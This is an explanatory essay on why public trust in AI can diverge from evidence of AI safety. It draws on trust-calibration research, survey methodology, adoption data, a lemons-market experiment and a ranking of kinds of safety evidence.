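# When public trust in AI and the evidence of its safety diverge

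## What it means for trust to match safety

Trust in artificial intelligence is a person's willingness to depend on an AI system when the result is uncertain and a mistake would harm that person. A system's safety is a matter of how often, and how badly, it causes harm. People can trust a dangerous system or avoid a safe one, so a measure of trust is evidence about safety only if the two are related. Engineers and psychologists have studied this kind of trust since at least the 1980s, at first in people who worked with autopilots and factory control systems, and later in users of medical software, driverless cars and chatbots. Pollsters now measure public trust in AI as well, and readers often take the results as a sign of how safe the technology is.

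People's trust in an AI system can depend very little on how well it performs. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) describes an October 2025 experiment on explainable AI (XAI), in which 418 adults in the United Kingdom judged the output of a system that sorts images of skin lesions into melanomas and harmless moles. Each participant saw one of five sets of 15 cases, and the system's predictions were better in some sets than in others. Before telling participants anything about the system, the researchers asked how ready they were to trust AI in general. At the end, participants completed a 30-item questionnaire about their trust in this particular system. The set of cases they had seen explained 0.2% of the variation in those final scores. Adding several facts about each person raised the explained share by 14.5 percentage points, and among those facts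 only the general readiness to trust AI was a significant predictor. Participants who arrived inclined to trust AI tended to trust this system at the end, for a reason unrelated to how well it detects cancer. Nobody told them which predictions were wrong, so they had to rely on the scores and heat map on the screen, as most people who use a health app at home do.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

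*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review on which much later work builds, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone reach their goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". An older definition, which the review calls the most widely used, treats trust as an intention rather than an attitude: a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. Under both definitions, trust is a state of a person, so inspecting the system will not reveal it.

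*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg, 2020) holds that trust exists only where the person trusting is vulnerable to some risk. A loan officer who acts on an AI credit score can lose money if the score is wrong, so it makes sense to ask whether she trusts it. If she has already worked out the answer herself, she loses nothing if the software is wrong, and her opinion of it doesn't measure trust.

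Trustworthiness is a property of the system. Jacovi and Miller define it relative to a "contract", a stated expectation about how the system will behave. A system is trustworthy to a contract if it is capable of keeping it. The same system can keep some contracts and break others. For example, a program may read medical scans accurately but leak patients' records, or it may be accurate only on scans that resemble its training data. Calling such a program trustworthy is therefore incomplete without saying what it can be trusted to do.

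Perceived trustworthiness is what people believe about those properties. Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* that researchers use "trustworthiness" both for an objective attribute of a system and for people's impression of it. A survey in which 80% of users rate an app as trustworthy measures their impression. Perceived trustworthiness also differs from trust, which involves a willingness to be vulnerable to the system. A man may believe that a mole-checking app is right nineteen times in twenty and still insist on seeing a dermatologist, because an error could kill him. Survey respondents rarely make this distinction. In the skin-lesion study, ratings of trust and of trustworthiness correlated at 0.93, and Ventura and colleagues merged them into one measure.

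Reliance is a behaviour, and it can occur without trust. An insurance clerk may distrust a fraud-detection tool but rely on it because her employer requires her to. People can also trust a system without relying on it. Lee and See mention operators who trust an automated system and intend to use it, but have no time to switch it on or find that the effort outweighs the benefit. In their account, beliefs influence attitudes, attitudes influence intentions, and intentions influence behaviour, but other factors also play a part, such as workload or a person's confidence in doing the job by hand. The number of people who use a system is therefore weak evidence that they trust it, and even weaker evidence that it is safe.

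### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the system can do. They draw a graph with the system's capability along the bottom and the person's trust up the side, and calibrated trust lies on the diagonal. Above the line is overtrust. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Below the line is undertrust, as among paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit. (Lee and See call this "distrust", but the word is more useful for an active belief that a system may work against one's interests, which a person with no opinion does not have.)

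Trust can match safety on average and still be wrong about individual systems. Suppose a doctor rates her trust in every diagnostic program at 80 out of 100, while their accuracy ranges from 60 to 100 and averages 80. Her average trust is right, but it doesn't help her choose which program to use. Lee and See call this poor resolution, meaning that large differences in capability produce little or no difference in trust.

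They add specificity, which is about exactly what someone trusts. Functional specificity is high when someone trusts each part of a system according to its merits. Temporal specificity is high when trust follows changes in capability from moment to moment instead of only over the long run. The psychologist Robert Hoffman, whom Jacovi and Miller quote, shows both kinds with his word processor. He trusts it with simple documents, expects it to crash on long ones, and becomes wary after every upgrade. Users of AI products need the same habits. A chatbot that is safe to ask about recipes may not be safe to ask about drug doses, and its maker can replace the model behind it without changing the product's name.

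Calibration compares people's trust in a system with evidence of how well the system works, so it requires measuring both. In *How Much Trust is Enough?*, Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026) tried to define a healthy range of scores on a standard trust questionnaire. They showed 711 people a video of about two minutes on police facial recognition, and 227 people a news segment on paying by face. They then matched the questionnaire scores to phrases running from "I completely do not trust it" to "I trust it completely". Their scheme treats moderate-to-high trust as appropriate and complete trust as a possible sign of overtrust. Beltrão and colleagues do say that users of the scale must interpret scores in context, but the range itself doesn't account for how well either system works. The same score would count as healthy whether the police software misidentified one person in a million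 or one in ten.

### Right by luck

Even when trust matches capability, why they match is still an open question. Jacovi and Miller call trust warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it. To test this, they propose measuring people's trust, making the system worse or better, and then measuring trust again. The size of the change in trust indicates how much of it was warranted.

A nurse might trust a sepsis alarm because it bears the name of a hospital she admires. She expects it to catch about 90% of cases, and it does. Then a software update cuts the rate to 60%, but her trust stays the same because the name does. Before the update, her trust matched the alarm's performance only by luck. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) allows for such cases, in which trust is appropriate but unwarranted. Trust can also be warranted but miscalibrated.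 A colleague who reads the alarm's monthly record, and always assumes it will do ten points better than the record shows, trusts it too much. Her trust is still warranted, because it would fall if the alarm's performance did.

Jacovi and Miller give the example of a polished interface. Developers with large budgets tend to build both good interfaces and good models, so a buyer who judges by the interface will often choose well. Across a market, the buyer's trust might even show respectable resolution. The trust is still unwarranted, and it will mislead the buyer the first time a developer spends the money only on the interface. Jacovi and Miller cite an experiment by Ghassemi and colleagues in which an interface raised doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly raising their accuracy.

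Most people cannot observe an AI system enough to learn how often it fails. Their trust can still be warranted if it is based on test results, records of the system in use, or what an expert tells them. Jacovi and Miller describe this as, in essence, trust in the evaluation scheme. Such trust is only as good as the test, and it depends on someone reporting bad results as readily as good ones.

Jacovi and Miller choose not to extend the idea from systems to companies, because a person or an organisation can be able and willing to keep a promise and still fail through bad luck, which makes blame hard to assign. A looser version of their question still applies to companies: would the public trust a company less if its safety work got worse?

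### Is more trust a good thing?

The philosopher Onora O'Neill thinks we should aim to trust the trustworthy and refuse trust to everyone else, rather than simply to trust more. In a 2013 talk, *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, she called more trust "a stupid aim" and pointed to the clients of the fraudster Bernard Madoff, who had trusted too much. Placing trust well means judging whether someone is competent, honest and reliable at a particular task. O'Neill might trust a certain schoolteacher to teach a class to read, but not to drive the school minibus.

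O'Neill had argued against inferring trustworthiness from opinion polls in a 2009 lecture, *What makes a Good Auditor?*. Pollsters collect attitudes, and an attitude that ignores the evidence is still a valid answer to a poll, whereas a judgement that ignores it is a bad judgement. In 2007, 90% of respondents to an Ipsos MORI poll in Britain said that they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth, and 18% said so of journalists. These figures don't measure how often doctors or journalists lie, which is harder to research because untrustworthy people have to hide what they are. Inferring trustworthiness from trust is like an advertiser claiming that 50,000 buyers of a biscuit cannot be wrong, to which O'Neill replied, "They jolly well can". She was equally critical of misplaced mistrust, citing parents who refused the MMR vaccine and exposed their children to measles.

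O'Neill allows an exception in a note to *Trust and Accountability in a Digital Age* (2019), where she accepts that consumer rankings can help people place trust if a representative sample has rated a standardised product. A kettle might qualify, but an AI chatbot hardly does, since its users ask it for very different things and the underlying model changes. Even with kettles, buyers would have to notice the fault, which is a lot to expect when the harm is rare or slow to appear.

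One bad outcome does not prove that trust was badly placed. People need trust because guarantees are incomplete, as O'Neill said in her 2002 Reith Lectures. If a system is safe 99 times in 100, the user who has the one bad outcome may still have trusted it as much as its safety justified.

### Can anyone trust a machine?

O'Neill's tests were made for people, and honesty is hard to look for in a skin-lesion classifier. Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, argues that AI is not the kind of thing anyone can trust. Some philosophical accounts of trust require the trusted party to have emotions towards the person who trusts it, and others require that people can hold it responsible for what it does. AI meets neither condition. It does satisfy a third account, which defines trust as a rational expectation about performance, but Ryan calls this a form of reliance rather than trust. By reliance he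 means the attitude people have to a tool they expect to work, not behaviour like the insurance clerk's. He also warns that talk of trustworthy AI can draw responsibility away from the people who develop and use it.

Jacovi and Miller answer that people attribute intentions to AI systems and so feel betrayed when the systems fail, as they would not if a stool collapsed. Ryan could accept this claim about users' psychology and reply that the users are mistaken. Philosophers have not agreed on how trust and reliance are related, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*. The comparison with safety does not depend on their agreement, because it still works if "trust" is replaced with "willingness to rely". A person can be more or less willing to rely on an AI system than the evidence supports.

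Ryan's worry about responsibility is harder to dismiss. A model can be competent and reliable, but honesty can only belong to the people who build it, sell it and publish its test results. A respondent who says she trusts "AI" may mean the software or the company, and different evidence would be needed to justify each kind of trust.

### The case against calibration

Benk and Sokol (October 2026) object on different grounds to the whole exercise of matching trust to safety. In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, they imagine a hiker at a fork in the trail, in fog, with a thunderstorm on the way. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is true. The hiker takes it, finds no trees to shelter under, slips on the wet ground and injures his head. Benk and Sokol argue that his trust in the tool has almost no bearing on whether he decided well. Following the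 tool was only one way of coping with uncertainty, and he could also have waited, turned back or called someone more experienced.

Benk and Sokol's general argument rests on decision theory's distinction between small-world problems, where the options and possible outcomes are known, and large-world problems, where they are not and perhaps could not be. Calibration, they say, makes sense only in small worlds. It requires someone who can tell whether the system's answer was correct, and a standard of correctness that doesn't change. In practice, people work out what they want as they decide, and the AI may change their minds. Researchers who study calibration in medicine or law therefore tend to narrow the problem until it has a right answer. Benk and Sokol's claim is that their field applies calibration well beyond the problems it was made for, not that trust is irrelevant.

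The story of the hiker is weaker than the argument it introduces. He was right to trust the tool about distance. His mistake was using its answer about distance to decide a question about shelter in a storm, a failure of what Lee and See (2004) called functional specificity. Jacovi and Miller would say he relied on a contract nobody had offered him.

The point about missing standards is stronger, though it applies less to safety than to good decisions in general. Nobody can grade the hiker's choice against the one he did not make, but a mountain rescue service can compare injuries per thousand hikers who followed the tool with the rate among similar hikers who did not. That comparison provides a standard for judging trust, even where each decision is a large-world problem. The method doesn't work when the harm has not happened yet or nobody has thought to count it. In those cases Benk and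 Sokol are right, and whether people trust the system too much has no numerical answer.

### Three kinds of drift

Where evidence of safety exists, public trust can differ from it in level, in the ranking of systems, or in how it changes over time. In an invented example, two AI assistants, Alder and Birch, answer questions about health. Each year a pollster asks the public how many of every 100 answers from each assistant would be safe to follow, and an auditor checks a sample of 100 answers from each to count how many are.

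| Assistant and year | Public's estimate | Auditor's count | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder, first year | 80 | 95 | −15 |
| Birch, first year | 90 | 85 | +5 |
| Alder, second year | 80 | 95 | −15 |
| Birch, second year | 92 | 75 | +17 |

Level drift is the gap in the last column. *CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) presents a chatbot that calculates this gap while people use it and treats trust as calibrated when the gap is within a set threshold. With a threshold of 5, the public undertrusts Alder in both years, is acceptably calibrated on Birch in the first year, and overtrusts it in the second. The gap is less exact than it looks. Ding and colleagues stress that both of their numbers are estimates, and they found that their figure for the system started from a general benchmark instead of evidence about the task at hand. Both numbers must also be in the same units. The invented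 pollster could subtract because she asked about perceived trustworthiness in the auditor's own terms. She could not have done so if she had asked "how much do you trust Birch?"

Ranking drift occurs when the public and the auditor rank the assistants in different orders. In both years, the public ranks Birch first and the auditor ranks Alder first. In the first year, the level of trust in Birch is within the threshold, but a person choosing between the two assistants would still choose the worse one.

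Movement drift is a difference between trust and measured safety in the direction or size of their change. Between the two years, Birch's safe answers fell by 10 while the public's estimate rose by 2. Comparing orders or directions requires no common unit, so ordinary survey data can support both checks. Movement is also relevant to warrant, because trust that holds steady or rises while the evidence worsens is unlikely to have come from the evidence, unless the news has not reached people yet.

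A less careful pollster might have asked about "AI health assistants" in general. If people answered with the average of their two estimates, she would have recorded 85 in the first year, when the true average was 90, and 86 in the second, when it was 85. The gap she measured would have shrunk from five points to one, even though Birch became more dangerous that year and the public trusted it more.

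## Reading trust surveys and adoption figures

In autumn 2025, two organisations surveyed Americans less than three weeks apart about how much they trusted AI. One found that 32% trusted it and the other found that 50% did. Public opinion is unlikely to have moved by 18 points in that time, so most of the gap must come from differences in the questions, the answers counted as trust and the people surveyed. Anyone comparing trust with safety needs these details first, because the public might seem to trust a system too much based on one figure and too little based on the other.

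### Two polls of one public

The lower figure comes from Edelman's *Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads* (2025), an online poll by a public relations firm. Respondents answered the question "How much do you trust the below technology?" by rating AI from 1 to 9. Edelman counts ratings of 6 to 9 as trust. It counts people who chose 5, the midpoint, as neither trusting nor distrusting AI, but they still lower the percentage who trust it.

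The higher figure is from NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026). NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, asked "In general, how much do you trust the information provided by AI?" and offered four answers. 5% of respondents chose "a lot of trust", 45% "some trust", 31% "not much" and 19% "no trust at all". There was no midpoint, so undecided respondents had to choose between trust and distrust, and "some trust" is a mild choice. NORC also asked about information, whereas Edelman asked about the technology as a whole. Someone who fears that governments will use AI to watch him might give the technology a 3 and still have some trust in what a chatbot tells him about gardening.

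These two polls cannot show how much each difference contributed. To find out, a pollster would have to split one sample at random and give each half a different wording.

The answers to one survey question can also support very different headlines. For the Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) asked 5,119 adults how much confidence they had in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. The answers were "a great deal" (2%), "quite a bit" (6%), "some" (25%), "not too much" (38%) and "none" (21%), and most of the rest were not sure. The share of adults with confidence in companies is therefore 33%, or 8% if "some" is excluded.

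*The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) presents a survey by the polling company Morning Consult under the heading "Nearly two-thirds of Americans distrust AI". Of those surveyed, 15% trusted AI a lot, 22% some, 27% a little and 36% not at all. The two-thirds figure includes the 27% who trusted AI a little, and "distrust" is an odd description of that answer.

In *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed people in 47 countries for the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. They describe 54% as "wary", which includes people who are unsure about trusting AI as well as those who are unwilling. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports the latest of its surveys with Bentley University. It found that 27% of Americans trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier.

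| Survey | Sample | Question | Answers counted as trust | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edelman | About 1,000 people online in each of five countries, October 2025 | "How much do you trust the below technology?" | 6 to 9 on a 9-point scale | China 87%, Brazil 67%, Germany 39%, UK 36%, US 32% |
| Gillespie and colleagues | 48,340 people online in 47 countries, November 2024 to January 2025 | Willingness to trust AI systems | Willing (not unsure or unwilling) | 46% overall; 57% in emerging and 39% in advanced economies |
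| NORC | 1,090 US adults, November 2025 | "In general, how much do you trust the information provided by AI?" | "A lot" or "some" | 50% |
| Gottfried and colleagues | 5,119 US adults, February 2026 | Confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | "Quite a bit" or more; "some" or more | 8%; 33% |
| Laughlin | 1,048 US adults, May 2026 | "In general, how much do you trust AI, if at all?" | "A lot" or "some" | 37% |
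| Gallup | US adults, 2026 | Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly | "A lot" or "some" | 27% |

A writer could cite any of the American figures in the table, from 8% to 50%, as the share of Americans who trust AI. None of the survey questions is about how often AI causes harm, so no one can subtract a safety record from the answers the way the invented pollster did with Alder and Birch.

### What respondents have in mind

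"AI" covers everything from spam filters to driverless cars, and most pollsters let respondents decide what it means. When Gottfried and colleagues asked people to name the first type of AI that came to mind, 29% named chatbots, followed by robots and science fiction at 8%. Medical AI was named by 1%, and driverless cars by less than 0.5%. An American figure for trust in "AI" is therefore largely a judgement of chatbots, and it would be a mistake to compare it with the crash record of driverless cars.

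Gillespie and colleagues reduced this ambiguity by describing a use of AI before asking about it. They randomly assigned each respondent to one of four topics: generative AI, AI that helps doctors diagnose and treat patients, AI that helps employers hire and promote staff, or AI systems in general. But the headline figure, that 54% of respondents were wary, combines all four topics, so evidence about medical AI can only be compared with the answers about medical AI.

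Even "medical AI" may be too broad a category. In a June Pew survey reported in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026), 60% of US adults were uncomfortable with AI for tasks like diagnosis and treatment, and 30% were comfortable. But the share of people open to AI varied across the tasks in the survey. It was highest for translating for patients and lowest for deciding insurance claims.

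The question may also be about people or companies rather than software. Laughlin gives two Morning Consult figures for the AI industry in spring 2026. When Morning Consult asked whether each of ten named AI brands would "do the right thing", average net trust (the share who trust minus the share who distrust) was +8.5. When it asked whether "AI companies" as a group could be trusted to use AI responsibly, net trust was −14. People may think better of a product they know than of an industry they read about, though the two questions also set different standards for the companies.

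Edelman found a similar split over who tells the truth about generative AI. In the United States, 27% trusted "CEOs" to do so, but 50% of employees trusted "my CEO". *AI has failed to win people's trust*, Lahiri's article for Euronews, describes a poll of 1,088 people in which a majority distrusted each of nine named technology leaders. Microsoft's Satya Nadella was the least distrusted, at 65%. Lahiri does not say who the respondents were, which matters a good deal when interpreting these figures. In Pew's survey, respondents trusted regulators less than companies.

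Small differences in what a survey asks people to trust companies to do can also change the result. According to Good Morning America, a CNN poll in June 2026 found that 69% of Americans trusted AI developers "a little" or "not at all" to do what is best for their users. In Pew's survey, the share with little or no confidence that companies would develop and use AI responsibly was ten points lower. Both figures could be right, because a company can act responsibly towards society and still put its profits ahead of its users.

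Some widely reported figures do not measure trust. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) reports Pew's latest finding that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI. A person can be concerned about AI because she expects it to work, but Lahiri uses this figure as evidence that AI has failed to win people's trust. The share has also been steadier than the headline suggests, staying between 50% and 52% since it jumped from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023.

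### Worries about jobs and privacy

Fear of losing work probably lowers the trust in AI that many people report, although it has little to do with whether an AI system is safe to use. People may even fear for their jobs because they think the technology works, since few employers would replace their staff with software that didn't. Gallup found that the share of Americans who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 73% to 79% between 2025 and 2026, as trust in businesses' use of AI fell. Yet Americans were less likely than in 2023 to think that AI performs worse than people at driving or at giving financial or medical advice. A low opinion of AI's abilities is therefore a poor explanation for the recent fall in trust.

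Privacy is harder to separate from safety, because a leak of medical records harms people. But showing that an AI system protects privacy requires different evidence from showing that it is accurate, and pollsters often combine the two concerns. Edelman asked people who rarely or never use AI why, and put 70% of the Americans among them under the heading "trust issues". That heading covers worries about how AI companies use data and whether they protect it, as well as the answer "I do not trust AI technology", which 43% of the Americans chose. In China the heading covered 43% of the same group, and only 5% said they did not trust the technology. Publishing accuracy tests would therefore address a concern that few of these Chinese respondents had raised.

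### People without an opinion

Pollsters handle uncertain respondents in several ways, each with a different effect on the result. Gottfried and colleagues offered "not sure" as an answer and published how many chose it. Gillespie and colleagues count unsure people as wary. The answers to Morning Consult's general trust question add up to 100% without a "don't know" category, although 16% of the same sample had no opinion on how widely society should adopt AI.

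The choice matters most for companies that few people know. Averaged across the leading AI brands in Laughlin, 25% of Americans trusted the brand, 17% distrusted it and 58% had no opinion. These answers yield three results:

- Among all adults, 25% trust the average brand.
- Net trust is 25 minus 17, or +8.
- Awareness-adjusted trust, which leaves out people with no opinion, is 25 out of 42, or about 60%.

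All three are correct. An advertiser would prefer the last and a critic the first, and neither would be lying.

Net trust can also hide a change as a company becomes better known. Suppose 10% of people trust a new company and 5% distrust it. A year later, 20% trust it and 15% distrust it. Net trust is +5 in both years, but among people with an opinion, the share who trust the company has fallen from 67% to 57%.

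### Comparing countries

The gap between 87% trust in China and 32% in the United States is far too large to be sampling error, but it could exaggerate the real difference because people in different countries may use the same scale differently. Some people tend to agree with any statement, for example, or to choose high numbers on any scale. Survey researchers call these habits response styles.

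Edelman's Chinese results show some signs of this. Respondents rated whether they trusted eleven kinds of people to tell the truth about generative AI, and between 80% and 88% of Chinese respondents trusted each kind. Scientists who study AI scored 87%, and online influencers 84%. In the United States, the range was 27% to 71%. Trust that varies so little between scientists and influencers has poor resolution, in Lee and See's terms, whatever the reason. Also, 85% of the Chinese respondents who trusted AI agreed that generative AI was being forced on them whether they wanted it or not, compared with 48% of Americans who trusted it. A habit of agreeing would produce this pattern, although people can also trust something that others impose on them.

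Answers to other questions in the poll suggest that much of the gap is real. Edelman also had people choose between two opposite predictions, so a habit of agreeing with statements would not affect their answers. In China, 73% predicted that generative AI would lift people out of poverty rather than force them into it, compared with 33% in the United States. Chinese respondents do seem to expect more good from AI. It is unknown how much of the 55-point difference in trust would remain with a better measure.

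Translation is another difficulty. Gillespie and colleagues used back-translation, in which one translator puts a question into the local language and another puts it back into English to compare with the original. This catches mistakes, but it cannot guarantee that people would agree they are "willing to trust" as readily in Japanese as in Portuguese. The samples also differ. Edelman warns that where fewer people have internet access, online samples tend to be younger, more urban and richer than the population. That probably raises the trust figures, since Gillespie and colleagues found more trust among younger people and higher earners.

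Changes in trust within a country are safer to compare than levels of trust between countries, because a response style that stays constant cancels out. On Edelman's measure, trust in AI rose by 14 points in Brazil, 10 in the United Kingdom, 9 in China and 6 in Germany between November 2023 and October 2025. The 2-point rise in the United States is smaller than the poll's margin of error.

### Use and trust in the United States

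Adoption figures also differ between surveys, although they seem more solid than trust figures because a person either uses a chatbot or doesn't. Gottfried and colleagues found in February 2026 that 49% of US adults ever use an AI chatbot. Three months later, Rainie and Anderson (2026), in *Human Purpose in Peril*, found that 65% had used a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, in the past week. The share who used one in the past week should not exceed the share who ever use one, and growth over three months is unlikely to account for the whole difference. The samples may have differed, or respondents may have counted different products.

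Changes in question wording can also distort a trend. In 2024, Pew asked whether people had ever used a chatbot, and 33% said they had. By 2026 the question was "Do you ever use" one, which leaves out people who tried one once and gave up. The rise from 33% to 49% therefore probably understates how many more people have tried a chatbot.

Morning Consult tracks both use and trust. In Laughlin's report, the share of Americans who use AI chatbots rose from 31% in May 2024 to 49% in April 2026. Average net trust in ten AI brands at first also rose, from about 6 at the start of 2025 to about 12 that October. It then fell to 8.5 by April 2026 while use continued to grow, so rising use was not a sign of rising trust over those last six months.

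The fall is less certain than it looks on the chart. Trust in April 2026 was still higher than at the start of 2025. In a breakdown by audience, the report also gives a net trust of 11.7 for all respondents in March and April 2026. It doesn't explain why this differs from 8.5, and the difference is almost as large as the fall. But other American surveys also show trust falling. Gallup found that trust in businesses' use of AI fell in 2026 after two years of improvement. In Morning Consult's general question, the share who do not trust AI at all rose from 27% in August 2025 to 36% in May 2026.

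None of this means that AI became less safe that winter. Laughlin notes that the decline coincided with bad publicity over layoffs, deepfakes and mental health incidents, but did not test whether the publicity caused it. The decline was also partisan. Net trust dropped from above 12 to 7.4 among Democrats but stayed near 18 among Republicans. Members of both parties can use the same chatbots, so a change in the products is unlikely to explain why only one party lost trust in them.

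Among the public, people who use AI more trust it more. NORC found that 80% of daily users had at least some trust in information from AI, compared with 20% of people who never use it. Trust may lead people to use AI, or use may build trust, and a single survey can't distinguish between these explanations. Overall use can also rise without a rise in trust, for example if doubtful people start using AI because their employers expect it.

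### Why people use what they distrust

A fifth of the daily AI users in NORC's survey had little or no trust in the information AI gave them. In a worldwide survey, Gillespie and colleagues found that 66% of people use AI regularly and 46% are willing to trust it, so at least 20% use it regularly without being willing to trust the kind of AI the survey asked about.

One reason is that some employees have to use AI at work, like the insurance clerk with her fraud-detection tool, or feel they have to. Half of the employees in Gillespie and colleagues' study felt they would be left behind if they didn't use AI. Among Americans who distrust AI, 67% told Edelman that generative AI was being forced on them.

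Adoption figures can include people who never decided to use AI. Search engines now place AI summaries above their ordinary results, and Eddy (2026), in *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*, found that 77% of US adults come across them at least sometimes. When Gottfried and colleagues asked whether people read these summaries, 60% said yes and 10% were not sure. If a company counts everyone who sees a summary as a user of its AI, the total reflects the company's decision to show summaries by default.

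AI can also be useful in spite of its errors. Gillespie and colleagues found that people had more faith in AI's technical ability than in its safety, security or effects on society, which they think helps explain why people use it despite their doubts. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports that 15% of US adults got news from chatbots at least sometimes in August 2026, up from 9% a year earlier. Of those who ever do so, 57% said they came across inaccurate information at least sometimes, so their use does not imply that they think the news is accurate. Only 1% of adults preferred chatbots to other ways of getting news.

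Many uses also carry little risk. Someone who asks a chatbot for a quiz question loses almost nothing if the answer is wrong, so she hardly needs to trust it. But low stakes don't explain all chatbot use. In Pew's February survey, 42% of chatbot users sometimes asked for medical advice, and 20% used chatbots for emotional support.

Not using AI is also a poor sign of distrust. Gottfried and colleagues asked people who don't use chatbots why not. Lack of interest was a major reason for 60%, doubts about accuracy for 45%, and not knowing how to use one for 29%.

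### An experiment with hidden lemons

Surveys cannot show whether people use better AI systems more, because nobody knows the true quality of every system the respondents use. In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) built an artificial market in which they knew the quality of every system. They started from the economist George Akerlof's 1970 paper on the "market for lemons", which are products with hidden defects, such as bad used cars. If buyers can't tell lemons from good cars, they will only pay a price that reflects the average quality, and the owners of good cars may refuse to sell at that price.

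The 330 participants each completed 30 rounds, ten on each of three tasks: judging whether skin images showed cancer, whether loan applications should be approved and whether hotel reviews were genuine. In every round they could decide for themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. A correct decision earned them 30 coins, worth about ten US cents, whether they or the AI made it. The good systems were right 90% of the time and the lemons 15%. Based on earlier studies, the researchers expected people working alone to be right about 55% of the time.

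The experiment had a 3 by 2 design. The researchers varied the number of lemons among the ten systems (three, six or nine) and what participants could see, which was either only the systems' names (no disclosure) or the names and an accuracy score from a test (partial disclosure). All the good systems had high scores, but so did a third of the lemons, which performed badly in use. A low score therefore always meant a lemon, while a high score made a good system more likely but not certain. Each of the six combinations had 50 participants.

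Another 30 people formed a benchmark group with full disclosure. Nine of their ten systems were lemons, but they could also see the quality of each system's training data, which was enough to identify the one good system with certainty.

Nobody told participants how many lemons there were, though they knew the proportion stayed the same. They learned after every round whether the decision had been correct. A new set of systems then replaced the old one, so they could not find a good system and stay with it.

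These numbers determine the best strategy. With three lemons, a system picked at random would be right 67.5% of the time, compared with the 55% expected of a person deciding alone. With six lemons, picking at random is worse than deciding alone, but picking among the high-scoring systems is better. With nine, people without full disclosure should not delegate. The last column below pools the no-disclosure and partial-disclosure groups, using the numbers of decisions that Erlei and colleagues report.

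| Lemons among ten systems | Chance that a random pick is right | Chance that a pick with a high score is right | Decisions delegated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67.5% | 81% | 60% |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | 48% |
| 9 | 22.5% | 34% | 33% |

Participants used AI less when more of the systems were lemons, but they adjusted far too little. With three lemons they delegated too rarely, and with nine they still delegated a third of their decisions to systems that would usually get them wrong. They overestimated the number of lemons when there were few and underestimated it when there were many, and 30 rounds of feedback did not significantly improve their estimates.

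Partial disclosure changed which systems people chose but had no significant effect on how often they delegated. People who could see the scores picked fewer lemons in all three markets, and with three lemons they earned about 36 more coins per task than people who could not. The gain was about 24 coins with six lemons and was not statistically significant with nine. Someone who saw only the adoption rate would have concluded that the labels made no difference, although they raised users' earnings in two of the three markets.

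With full disclosure, participants could have delegated every decision to a system that was right 90% of the time. They delegated 57.7% of decisions, at an average cost of 147 coins. Erlei and colleagues suggest that overconfidence, a wish to stay in control or lingering distrust may explain this, but they did not measure any of these.

Compared with the first row of the table, this result suggests that adoption is a poor sign of quality. People delegated about 60% of decisions in a market where three in ten systems were lemons, and about 58% in a market where nine in ten were lemons but everyone could spot the good one. These rates alone don't show how many bad systems were on sale. Data on which systems people picked would be more informative, since users with full disclosure almost always avoided the lemons.

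The market was artificial in ways that could make real adoption either more or less informative. A system that is right 15% of the time on questions with two possible answers is much worse than guessing. Few real products are that bad, and milder defects would be harder to notice. Participants also learned at once whether each decision was correct, while a person who takes a chatbot's advice about a rash may never find out. On the other hand, the constantly changing pool prevented participants from returning to a system that had served them well, as real users can. If a programmer tests every piece of code an AI tool writes and keeps using the tool for a year, her continued use is some evidence that it works, but much weaker evidence that its code is free of security flaws her tests don't look for.

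## Gathering the evidence of actual safety

Finding out how often an AI system harms people is usually harder than asking them whether they trust it. Most of the harm goes unrecorded, and the company that sells the system often holds the best evidence. The table ranks six kinds of evidence by how directly they bear on harm.

| Kind of evidence | What it measures | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
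| Harm rate in use | Harms per mile, patient or conversation | The system may have had the easy cases |
| Randomised trial | The difference a system makes between similar groups | Other users and settings may differ, and rare harms may not appear |
| Test before release | Ability or behaviour on chosen tasks | The tasks may be unlike real use |
| Audit | Whether an outsider finds the developer's evidence convincing | The developer often controls what the auditor can see and publish |
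| Rating of company practice | Policies, disclosures and research | A company with good policies can sell a harmful product |
| Incident count | Harms that someone noticed and reported | Nobody knows how many uses to divide by |

Incident counts record real harm, but they rank last because a count alone gives no rate. The ranking is not by reliability. A good randomised trial is often better evidence than a harm rate, because the people who use a system may differ from those who don't.

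### Harm rates and easy cases

A harm rate is the number of harms divided by the number of chances to cause one. Operators of driverless cars can publish injury crashes per million miles because they record both. The maker of a chatbot knows how many conversations it hosts, but rarely learns what people did afterwards.

Even an accurate rate can mislead. Suppose a health service gives advice through a computer program and through nurses, and each handles 100,000 patients:

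| Patients | Serious harms, program | Serious harms, nurses |
|---|---|---|
| Mild cases | 9 in 90,000 (10 per 100,000) | 3 in 50,000 (6 per 100,000) |
| Severe cases | 20 in 10,000 (200 per 100,000) | 50 in 50,000 (100 per 100,000) |
| All cases | 29 in 100,000 | 53 in 100,000 |

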